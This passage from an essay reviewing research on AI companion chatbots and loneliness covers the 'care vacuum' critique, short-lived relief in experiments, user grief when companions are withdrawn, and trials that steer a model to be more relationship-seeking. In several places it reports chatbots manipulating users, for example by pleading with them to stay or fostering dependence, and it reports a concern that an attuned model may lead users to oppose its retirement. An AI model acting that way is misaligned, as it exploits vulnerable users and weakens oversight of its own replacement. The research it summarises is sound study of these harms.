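A more political charge is that companion apps sell individuals a remedy for a social failure. Muldoon and Parke describe a "care vacuum" left by falling public investment in mental health services, community infrastructure and welfare. Companies fill it with a cheap product that is always available. Customers get some relief, but loneliness comes to seem like a personal problem that a purchase can solve. Governments then face less pressure to restore what they cut, so the need persists and the companies keep their customers. Muldoon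 and Parke call the conflict in the companies' incentives the "engagement–wellbeing paradox", because a developer can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve.

In *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, Uğuz (2026) argues that children, bereaved people, isolated people and people with psychological disorders share a greater tendency to form intense attachments to an AI companion or rely on it too heavily. That makes them ideal users for a business that depends on engagement. Uğuz calls this discrimination, though the word is an awkward fit because the companies welcome these people instead of turning them away.

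In Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that offering people digital companions in place of policy reform "lets governments off the hook". He is especially critical of plans for robots in elder care, where he thinks each conversation with a machine deprives an older person of a chance to talk to a human.

The charge is hard to prove. It predicts that governments will do less about loneliness because companions exist, but none of these writers identifies a service that a government cut for that reason. Sparrow's objection to care robots is strongest where a human visitor would otherwise have come. People already pay for relief through therapy and dating apps, and this is not necessarily sinister. A therapist who charges by the session also earns more from a patient who recovers slowly, although the therapist answers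 to a professional body. Muldoon and Parke limit their argument to companion apps because the makers of general-purpose assistants have different financial incentives. Since most UK adults who seek company from AI use those assistants, much companion use falls outside Muldoon and Parke's version of the charge.

### Objections and replies

Loneliness long predates companion chatbots, which have spread in only a few years. According to Singapore Management University, Replika claims more than 42 million users and Character.AI reportedly has 20 million a month. WHO notes that experts disagree about whether loneliness is even increasing. If it is not, loneliness cannot explain why so many people suddenly started using companion chatbots. Defenders of the public-health view can answer that the chatbots' arrival explains the timing, while loneliness may still explain who uses them most.

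Advocates of treating isolation have a harder time defending how long it takes. A developer can change a chatbot's replies in days, while a town may need years to build a library and its residents longer to make friends there. Some social interventions are quicker, since a doctor can ask about chatbots at the next appointment and a volunteer can visit next week. But none of them will correct a chatbot's reply to a suicidal person tonight. That is a good reason to make the urgent product changes first, but not to put off the slower work, which will take just as long whenever it begins.

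Not everyone who came to harm was isolated, either. Most of the young companion users in the Gallup survey had a good friend in person. People with friends can still be lonely if they do not feel understood, but that cannot explain every case. If using a chatbot were enough to count a harmed user as lonely, no evidence could count against the symptom argument. It is better to concede that some people come to harm without being lonely, and that social interventions will do little for them.

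The most awkward objection is that companies can use "society should act" as an excuse. A company accused of fostering dependence can point to closed youth clubs and long waiting lists, and much of what it says will be true. But a harm can have more than one cause, and government neglect does not force anyone to design a chatbot that begs people to stay. A company that knows its customers are lonely can also foresee harm more easily. Muldoon and Parke point out that Replika markets itself as "the AI companion who cares", and a company that seeks out people in need of care has more reason to protect them.

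## The case for companions as relief where people are missing

Some researchers, many users and the companies that sell companion chatbots believe that these products do some good, especially for people with few others to talk to. On this view, taking a companion away or telling users that their attachment is a sickness can hurt the people regulators want to protect.

Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, defends relationships with it partly on behalf of disabled people who need a connection, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. She has a commercial interest in doing so. De Freitas, a less predictable defender whose team documented the manipulative farewells, accepts in *Can AI make us less lonely?* that it is reasonable to fear a future of shut-ins, but argues that society is doing so badly on loneliness that we should "keep an open mind on any tool that helps at all".

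### Whether companions make people feel less lonely

The main evidence comes from six studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). The first two looked for signs that people use companions because they are lonely. In 3,201 conversations with Cleverbot, an early companion app, about 5% of users' chats included an explicit statement of loneliness, and those chats lasted nearly twice as long as the rest. In app-store reviews, 19.5% of Replika's reviewers mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. The Replika reviewers who mentioned it rated the app higher than its other reviewers did. Those ratings do not show that Replika helped them, since lonely people may rate such apps more generously.

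In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned online participants to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another participant, on YouTube or doing nothing. A further group talked to a chatbot that the researchers presented as a person. In another experiment, participants used one of three chatbots that ran on the same model with different instructions: a caring companion called Jessie, a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, or a limited bot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Everyone rated how lonely they felt before and after, on a scale up to 100.

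| What people did for 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Talked to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talked to a chatbot they took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talked to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Used YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Did nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |
| **Comparison of three chatbots** | | | |
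| Caring companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | −8.7 |
| Formal assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | −2.1 |
| Limited bot | 36.6 | 37.1 | +0.5 |

In the first experiment, the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a human partner did, by roughly 0.25 SD. The fall in loneliness after YouTube could have been due to chance. But only 227 people remained across the five groups after exclusions, too few to show that a chatbot and a person reduce loneliness equally well. The human partner was also a stranger from the same crowd-work site, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a friend.

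The one-week study gives better evidence of how long the relief lasts. Each day, 314 people talked to the companion for 15 minutes, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Users' loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points per session, or 0.2 SD, with the sharpest fall on the first day. After their chats, they were clearly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. But most of each day's relief had gone by the next session, and it did not build up over the week. Loneliness declined gradually in both groups, no faster among the chatbot users. The abstract of the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the reductions as "momentary", a qualification missing from the 2024 abstract.

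De Freitas and his colleagues suggest that the companion works by making people feel heard, that is, listened to with attention, empathy and respect. In the comparison of three chatbots, people rated feeling heard at 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited bot. Feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage over the assistant than the quality of the conversation did. But people gave these ratings after the chat, so those in a better mood may have rated everything higher. The published version adds evidence that confiding in something and being distracted do not fully explain the relief. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a seminar by De Freitas, chatting with the companion reduced loneliness more than writing a journal did.

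### What a fall within one session can show

If a study has a comparison group, a drop in loneliness after a session is good evidence of the session's effect. Without one, part of the drop might have happened anyway, because people who report unusually high loneliness at one point tend to report less later. This matters for De Freitas's finding, also in Sasin's summary, that the loneliest participants gained most. Their loneliness scores had the most room to fall.

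Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find, or think about loneliness only because they have just answered questions about it. To address the second problem, De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment asked 713 people about loneliness only after the chat. Companion users scored 25.6 for loneliness and users of the limited bot scored 36.9, a gap of 0.4 standard deviations. The limited bot was a weak comparison, though in the earlier experiment it had not made people noticeably lonelier.

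This fall doesn't show whether the relief lasts or whether the person has anyone new to call. In the two-week student experiment mentioned earlier, mood improved after each chat, but only texting with a human peer reduced loneliness in a lasting way, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. The results also may not apply to apps on the market, because the researchers wrote Jessie's instructions to make her caring and had no subscription to sell.

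### What existing users report

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) offers early evidence from a late 2021 survey of 1,006 adult students who had chosen to use Replika and had used it for more than a month. On a standard scale, 43% were severely or very severely lonely. Half described Replika as a friend or companion, 18% reported something like therapy, and 24% credited it with positive changes in their lives, such as coping better with stress in a relationship. About 37% reported none of these benefits.

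The 3% Bernstein cites were 30 students who said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had not asked about this, so the researchers did not suggest it to them. But nobody can check what these students would have done without the app, and the sample excludes people who gave up on Replika within a month and would also exclude anyone who had died. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias. At the time, Replika referred users to crisis services when they typed words linked to suicide, depression or abuse, and clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges, so the students' reports, if accurate, are evidence for a companion with safeguards.

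A newer survey measured the comfort people get from an AI relationship separately from their general loneliness. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed answers from 467 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom who use AI socially, three-quarters of them through general-purpose assistants. They sorted users into five profiles, from people who treat the AI as a tool to an "intimate-bonded" group, who feel closest to it. The profiles explained 34% of the variation in how close and cared for people said the AI made them feel, but only 4% of the variation in their loneliness over the previous two weeks.

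The intimate-bonded users were the least lonely, scoring 2.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the most detached users. That counts against the assumption that anyone deeply attached to a chatbot is desperately lonely. It doesn't show that the attachment helped, because the survey was done only once and the intimate-bonded group had only about 30 people. Attachment also differs from dependence, which was associated with greater loneliness among the older users in Guangzhou.

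Sahandi and Banks found little sign that attached users are deluded about what they are talking to. Even the intimate-bonded group scored just below the midpoint of the scale when asked whether the AI could have experiences such as joy or fear. This fits Luria's point that very few users mistake a chatbot for a person.

### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and rejection on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, Replika let people who had joined before February restore their old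 companions.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts stayed high for nearly a month, and there was no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. Some posters were angry at losing a feature they had paid for, but many wrote as if they had lost a partner. In a separate survey, 120 Replika users expected to mourn their companion less than a pet, but more than a favourite car, app or game character. Both studies drew on online Replika communities, whose members are probably more attached than the average user.

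General-purpose assistants can provoke the same grief. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest that followed on X. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate grief in public. Still, OpenAI responded to the protest by bringing GPT-4o back as an option within days. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the company later announced that it would end developers' access to the model in February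 2026.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases in which a company altered or ended a companion. Half were responses to safety, legal or other outside requirements, such as app-store rules. For 19 of the cases, the study used software to look for signs of distress in about seven million Reddit posts and comments, adjusting for trends in unrelated forums. Anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and intense grief-related language all rose immediately after the changes. Reactions were generally worse when the change removed something that sustained the relationship, or when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations.

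These figures probably overstate the distress that a typical product change causes. Except where users lost access entirely, Do and colleagues included a change only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly. They also used software to detect suicidal language, which does not show whether anyone was in danger, and they followed each community for only 14 days.

Users' distress at losing a companion does not prove that it was good for them, since smokers also suffer when they quit. One researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* considers the fight to keep GPT-4o a safety concern in itself, because an emotionally attuned model may lead its users to oppose its retirement.

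Even so, withdrawing a companion can hurt users, and companies and regulators should consider that when they plan a restriction. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) reports that when Character.AI restricted users under 18, some wrote of "losing the only 'person' who listens". The restriction may still have been right, but how a company carries it out matters. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning before a chatbot disappeared reduced users' sense of loss, especially among the most attached. In 20 of their 30 cases, the company had given no adequate notice.

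### A chatbot or nobody

The strongest case for tolerating companions rests on harm reduction, an approach familiar from drug policy. Its aim is to make a risky activity less dangerous for people who will continue it anyway, without first demanding that they stop. For companions, this means comparing the chatbot with what a lonely person would do without it. A good friend would be better, but a woman who has no one to call at midnight may only have a choice between a chatbot and nothing.

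The first of De Freitas's experiments is directly relevant to this choice because the people who did nothing for 15 minutes became lonelier. However, the researchers barred them from using any device or talking to a person or pet, while someone at home can usually read, watch television or ring a helpline. Many people who use companions also have support from other people. In Maples's sample, 90% perceived medium or high support from those around them. The argument therefore applies fully only to some users, or at certain hours.

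Harm reduction also requires the chatbot to be safer than no chatbot. That standard is not demanding for someone who only wants company, but a reply that encourages a suicidal person's plan is worse than no reply. Harm reduction therefore depends on product safeguards, especially in a crisis, and is hard to reconcile with a companion that pleads with people to stay in the conversation.

Defenders object to safeguards that punish or shame. Some participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) said that the mechanisms meant to prevent harm had hurt them. One preferred Gemini's fixed banners, which give medical or legal caveats without changing the tone of the conversation. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that members insist they chose these relationships and reject the idea that the relationships are pathological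 substitutes. It recommends building on the advice that experienced users already give each other, and teaching people to recognise a healthy relationship and keep up their human ones. People who expect ridicule have a reason to hide how much they use a companion, even from a doctor who asks. But the most experienced users may also be the most attached, which is a weakness of relying on peer advice.

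### Whether relief weakens the drive to seek people

The main worry about harm reduction is that a chatbot that removes the discomfort of loneliness each evening may also remove the reason to ring a cousin or join a club. Loneliness may work somewhat like hunger, with the discomfort pushing people to find company. Psychiatric Times lists relief for isolated and housebound people among the benefits of companions, but warns that it may make returning to human relationships harder.

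Defenders can reply that loneliness does not reliably push people to socialise, because it also makes them warier of others and can lead them to withdraw further. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), in which people used a companion for 21 days, cites evidence that loneliness and the motivation to socialise may be only weakly linked. It also found no sign that vulnerable users were more likely to report effects on their relationships with family and friends. Among student Replika users who did not credit it with preventing suicide, 23% said it had stimulated their human relationships and 8% said it had displaced them, but 69% reported neither.

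The relief's short duration also supports the defenders' case. If loneliness returns by the next day, the chatbot has not permanently removed the signal to seek company. But someone who uses a companion every evening could suppress that signal just when they might otherwise have called someone.

Self-reports are also weak evidence on this point, because people may not notice that they have stopped inviting others. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026) found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, even though most had used them mainly for practical tasks. The worry is about habits that might form over months or years, and trials of one week or 21 days are too short to rule those out.

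The worry that a companion chatbot will discourage someone from meeting people deserves more weight when that person has more chances to meet them. A housebound widower who has outlived his friends may have few chances, and refusing him a companion would not create any. A teenager surrounded by classmates has many more, so she has more to lose if easy comfort makes her less inclined to take them.

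## Whether loneliness drives heavy use or the product creates it

A housebound widower and a teenager surrounded by classmates might each spend two hours a night with a companion chatbot. He may do it because nobody else is there, and she because the chatbot has made her want to come back. If most heavy users are like him, loneliness is the cause, and social interventions address it while product changes leave the need in place. If most are like her, the product creates the demand, and finding company for lonely people might not much reduce the hours people spend with chatbots.

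The dispute conflates why people start using a chatbot for company with why they go on to use it more. They could start because they are lonely and then use it more because of how the product is designed. Most studies have evidence on only one of these questions.

### Telling selection from effect

When heavy users are lonelier than other people, it may be because lonely people choose chatbots, which researchers call selection, or because chatbots make people lonelier. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, because both would produce the same result. Selection can also make a chatbot seem helpful. If the pensioners who use an assistant are the sociable ones whose grandchildren showed them how, they will be less lonely than non-users even if the assistant does nothing for them.

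Surveying the same people several times can help researchers tell the two explanations apart. They check whether, among people who were equally lonely in January, those who used chatbots more were lonelier by May. They also check whether, among people who used chatbots equally in January, the lonelier ones were using them more by May.

Research on older technologies suggests how much the starting point matters. Fam and Männikkö (2025), in *Loneliness and Problematic Media Use*, pooled 26 studies that followed 24,798 people and covered problematic use of the internet, smartphones, games and social media. Loneliness had a correlation of 0.28 with later problematic use, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Problematic use had a correlation of 0.29 with later loneliness. After they adjusted for how lonely people had been, or how much trouble they had already had with the technology, both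 figures fell to about 0.10. One way they made the adjustment was to combine three correlations:

β = (a − b × c) / (1 − c²)

Suppose loneliness in January has a correlation of 0.28 with problematic use in May and 0.30 with problematic use in January, and the correlation between problematic use in the two months is 0.60. Adjusting for problematic use in January reduces the link between loneliness and problematic use in May from 0.28 to (0.28 − 0.60 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²), or about 0.11. Most of the apparent effect of loneliness disappears because, in this example, lonelier people already tended to have more problematic use in January.

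The adjustment does not account for lasting differences between people. In every survey, a shy man may be lonelier than average and use chatbots more than average, without either causing the other. In a newer method, which *Adolescents' offline meetings with online contacts* explains, researchers first estimate each person's typical loneliness and chatbot use. They then check whether the man became lonelier than usual after a period in which he used chatbots more than usual.

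*The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied this method to four surveys of 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98 between 2011 and 2022. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later, and loneliness did not predict later use. Lonely people evidently do not turn to every technology that offers company. Unlike a chatbot, however, the internet can put them in touch with each other.

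Even the newer method fails when some event changes both loneliness and chatbot use. A woman who loses her job in March may feel lonelier by May and also have more free time to chat. Random assignment removes this problem. In a 21-day trial, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 participants to chat with a companion for ten minutes a day or to play word games, so lonely people should have been split about equally between the groups. But a trial that assigns people to use a chatbot cannot show who would have chosen to use one. Surveys are therefore the main evidence on whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots, and trials are better evidence on how chatbots then affect them.

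### A year of repeated surveys

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed adults four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Participants reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as regular conversation and companionship. Hedrih adds that between 26% and 30% had done so at each survey.

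Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated from others people had felt over the same four months, and with a broader measure of how socially connected they felt.

People who felt more emotionally isolated, or less socially connected, tended to use chatbots more four months later. When people used chatbots more, they also tended to feel more emotionally isolated at the next survey, as measured by a single question, but their sense of social connection did not reliably fall.

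In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the split. Social connection, as she and Folk measured it, is a fairly stable part of how people see themselves, so she would not expect chatbots to change it much. Feelings of isolation change more easily. If she is right, chatbot use made some people feel more isolated over the last few months without changing how socially connected they consider themselves.

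Chance could also explain the result. Answers to one question vary more at random than a score built from several, and testing several relationships makes a false positive more likely. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Many participants also dropped out, and only 979 completed all four surveys. So the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. The study found no fall in social connection, but a stable trait might take longer than four months to change.

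Hedrih reports that people felt less connected in the months after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, which is evidence against the view that companion use is a symptom of isolation. Other major events, such as moving house, did not predict more use either. Few people go through a breakup in any four-month period, so the surveys could have missed a modest rise. Still, the link between loneliness and chatbot use seems to come more from feelings that build up gradually than from sudden losses.

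Other studies that followed people over time disagree about the direction of the effect. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied adolescents. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* describes such findings as showing that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. Wanting to escape and wanting social contact explained part of the link. Huang and colleagues submitted their paper in September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, so the AI those teenagers depended on was a much worse companion than today's.

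*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* linked chatbot support to both lower and higher loneliness in the same group of students. Those who felt more supported by chatbots tended to be slightly less lonely at the next survey. But they also tended to be more anxious about dealing with people, and students with more of this anxiety were lonelier later. Chatbot support might therefore reduce loneliness directly while adding to it through social anxiety.

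*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that Dong and colleagues pooled 21 papers and found that greater chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness. It also notes that some scales of AI dependence may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence, such as needing ChatGPT to write a work email.

### Whether isolated people use chatbots more, and fare worse

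Small social networks seem to affect what people use a chatbot for more than how heavily they use it. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the full results of the survey of 1,131 Character.AI users first described in *The Rise of AI Companions*. They asked how many relatives and friends people could talk to about private matters. Those with fewer were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but the difference was small. About 12% of all users gave that reason, and a network one standard deviation smaller than average was associated with an increase of about three percentage points. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation.

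Network size had no detectable link with how intensively people used chatbots. The measure of intensity combined time spent, the number of chatbots people talked to, and how far the chatbots had become part of their emotional lives and daily routines. People who had used Character.AI for longer scored higher. That would happen if use led to more use, but also if people who didn't like the app had stopped using it before the survey. A 12-month follow-up in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the first explanation some support, since intensive early use predicted more companionship use later.

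Zhang and colleagues found that companion users had lower wellbeing than other users with similar intensity of use. This was true whether the researchers identified companion use from people's stated purpose, their descriptions of the relationship or chat transcripts. They had transcripts from 237 people, though Stanford HAI puts the number at 244. The wellbeing measure partly accounts for the result, because three of its six questions were about loneliness, social support and belonging. Someone who used a chatbot for company because they were lonely would score low from the start.

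The transcripts also suggest that much of the distress began before people used the chatbot. In the most revealing conversations, users described childhood trauma or remembered foster parents calling them "bad". About 61% of these conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low wellbeing could lead people to use companion chatbots.

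In the paper that Stanford HAI summarised, people with few close ties had lower wellbeing, and so did companion users, but the gap between companion users and others was much the same whatever the size of their networks. The data were about six and a half times more likely if network size made no difference to that gap than if it did. Isolated companion users were therefore worse off on average because the two disadvantages added up, with no sign that one made the other worse. Stanford HAI's summary gives the impression that intense use goes with poor wellbeing especially among people with small networks, which the paper does not support.

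Intensity of use, by contrast, was associated with higher wellbeing overall, and the association was stronger among people with fewer social ties. By the paper's coefficients, an increase of one standard deviation (SD) in intensity was associated with 0.36 points more wellbeing for someone whose network was one SD smaller than average, and 0.14 points more for someone whose network was one SD larger. Zhang and colleagues read the same result as a warning that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends. The coefficients are consistent with both readings, and a single survey cannot show which is right.

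The survey of older adults in Guangzhou fits the more favourable reading. Chen and colleagues expected companion use to matter most to people with few confidants, an idea known as social compensation. Someone with nobody to tell about a hospital appointment gains more from a willing listener than someone whose daughter rings every evening. That would explain why the gap in loneliness between users and non-users was widest among people with weak human ties. If the trend continued, the gap would close for people scoring about ten points above average on the Lubben scale, which measures social ties.

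Similarly, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between companion use and wellbeing was most positive among very lonely people. Both findings could still reflect selection, since isolated pensioners who are curious enough to try talking to an assistant may differ from those who aren't in ways that no questionnaire covers.

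In the Guangzhou survey, emotional dependence was also linked to loneliness even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for how often people used the chatbot. This suggests that how much people use a chatbot is a poor indicator of problems.

These surveys narrow the argument that companions will deepen social inequality. Isolated people are somewhat more likely to use chatbots for company, so more of them are exposed to whatever harm companion use does. The evidence does not show that the same use harms them more than other people. Severely lonely people may be an exception, and Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help them.

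### What happened when researchers changed the chatbot

Kirk and colleagues made one chatbot more or less relationship-seeking and randomly assigned participants to the different versions. This let them test what happens when the product changes, which surveys of existing users cannot show.

They used a method called steering. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, known as activations. Kirk and colleagues trained another list of numbers, a steering vector, that pushes these activations towards replies that invite a bond. They added it to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, at one of five strengths:

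steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

With the steering strength, λ, set to 0, the model behaved as usual. At +1, it was most sociable, and it joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences. At −1, it was cold and formal. Developers can also change a chatbot's manner with written instructions, but users can often get it to ignore them. Steering is harder to override, and researchers can vary its strength in small steps. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

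In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares people who used relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with those who used relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

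| Outcome | Average difference with relationship-seeking versions | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
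| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only before and after |

The warm versions lost their appeal partly because people tired of them and partly because others came to like the cold ones. Yet people with warm versions became sadder about ending conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. The researchers compare this with a pattern in addiction, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The excitement also fades in a healthy friendship, but friends usually come to feel better understood, while these users came to feel less understood.

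Kirk and colleagues also looked for this pattern in individuals and found that about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more for every 11. They call this a sign of dependency forming, which is a strong term for changes in how people rated a chatbot and how sad they felt when a chat ended.

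To avoid relying only on ratings, the researchers let participants choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and about 44% did. People who had chatted for a month were twice as likely to say goodbye as those in a separate trial who had talked to it only once, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

Four weeks of these conversations had no measurable effect on people's psychosocial health. Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot made people feel a little better just after a chat, but after a month they had made no detectable difference to emotional health or to social health, which covered loneliness and contact with friends and family. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. Comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests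 that this difference arose because the people discussing politics benefited, not because the personal conversations did harm.

People were randomly assigned to the chatbot versions, so the groups should have been about equally lonely at the start. Greater initial loneliness therefore cannot explain why those given the warm chatbots wanted AI companionship more. A product's design can create some of the demand for it, both among ordinary people and among those already devoted to a companion app.

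But the trial does not show that design creates heavy use. Participants followed a fixed schedule, so the researchers measured what people wanted, not how many hours they would have chosen to spend. Sadness at parting also rose among people using the cold versions, and much of the increase came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. Warmth added about six points out of 100. The warm versions did not make people lonelier, so the trial supports the suspected loop's link from design to attachment but not its link from attachment to isolation. A month may have been too short to detect the second link.

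Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, with λ around 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. A company that toned down an overly needy companion could therefore make it more attractive. General-purpose assistants may not be far from the peak. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking increased each year, with the typical 2025 model matching a λ of about 0.28.

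Because a warm chatbot's appeal fades, developers also have a reason not to rely on preferences from a single exchange when they train models, since people give those preferences when the appeal is strongest.

### Drifting into emotional use

Someone may come to rely on a chatbot without having looked for company. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare the process to making friends at work. A woman asks an assistant for help with a tense email and mentions that she is angry with her colleague. The assistant sympathises, so she tells it more the next time she is upset. She may come to prefer confiding in it to ringing a friend, who might be busy or take the colleague's side.

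The idea fits what Character.AI users told Zhang and colleagues. Of those who gave a main reason other than companionship for using chatbots, 47% still described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Some were probably describing a role in a story, since many people use Character.AI for fiction. Shi and colleagues also cite an analysis of a Reddit community where many people with AI companions had not been looking for one.

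The new paper's main evidence that such experiences alter later choices comes from a trial that Fang, Liu and colleagues ran with OpenAI and reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Two of the trial's researchers, Cathy Mengying Fang and Pattie Maes, also worked on the new paper. In the trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI about personal issues.

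Among those who discussed personal topics, preference for AI rose by 11.6% and preference for people fell by 10.3%. Among those free to discuss anything, preference for AI rose by 9.5% and preference for people fell by 5.4%. Neither preference changed much among those who discussed non-personal topics.

Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that a month of routine conversation can redirect people from human support. But "routine" doesn't describe the personal group's conversations, because the researchers had told them to discuss personal topics every day. The group assigned non-personal topics, whose task was most like ordinary office work, hardly changed. The open-ended group gives better evidence, since nobody told them to confide in the chatbot, but its shift away from people was about half as large as the personal group's.

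The trial also did not find that the shift affected people's lives within the month. Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the assigned conversation types on loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who would now rather tell ChatGPT about a quarrel may still tell their friends as well. But the changed preference could matter later, when a friend is slow to reply and ChatGPT is already open.

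Drift from useful tasks into personal conversation also complicates the usual argument about loneliness. If people arrive through useful tasks, a befriending scheme cannot reach them beforehand, because many were not lonely when they started. Shi and colleagues accept that lonely people remain overrepresented among those who seek emotional support from AI. Loneliness may affect what happens once the conversation turns personal, even if it wasn't why the person opened the assistant.

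### How far both causes operate at once

Loneliness and chatbot design probably both contribute to heavy use, mostly at different stages. Loneliness makes people somewhat more likely to seek a chatbot's company. A chatbot designed to encourage a bond then makes people want more of that company, whether or not they were lonely. Surveys that followed people for a year support the first claim. A randomised trial supports the second, so selection is less likely to explain that result. But the trial measured attachment after short, scheduled chats, while the surveys recorded what people chose to do in their own lives.

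There is less evidence that chatbot use in turn makes people lonelier. Folk and Dunn found this effect on one of two measures, and Kirk and colleagues did not find it over a month. The trial in which ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI assistants suggests such an effect, although most of them had used the assistants for practical tasks.

None of these influences is large enough to explain most heavy use. Having a small social network barely predicts who will use Character.AI for company and does not predict who will use it intensively. A chatbot's warmth increases attachment only modestly. Habit, boredom, a taste for interactive fiction and the usefulness of assistants may account for many of the hours people spend with chatbots. Someone who spends an evening inventing a detective story with one may not need therapy or regulatory protection.

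When people do come to harm, it may be impossible to assign shares of the blame to loneliness and product design. Suppose a lonely man spends two hours a day with a companion chatbot designed to win his affection. He would spend 40 minutes a day with a plainer chatbot, or 30 with the same companion if he had two friends nearby. Either change would remove most of his use, so it makes no sense to say that loneliness caused 60% of it and design the other 40%. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* gives a reason to expect such combinations, since lonely people may approach a companion as a safe substitute for human contact rather than a novelty.

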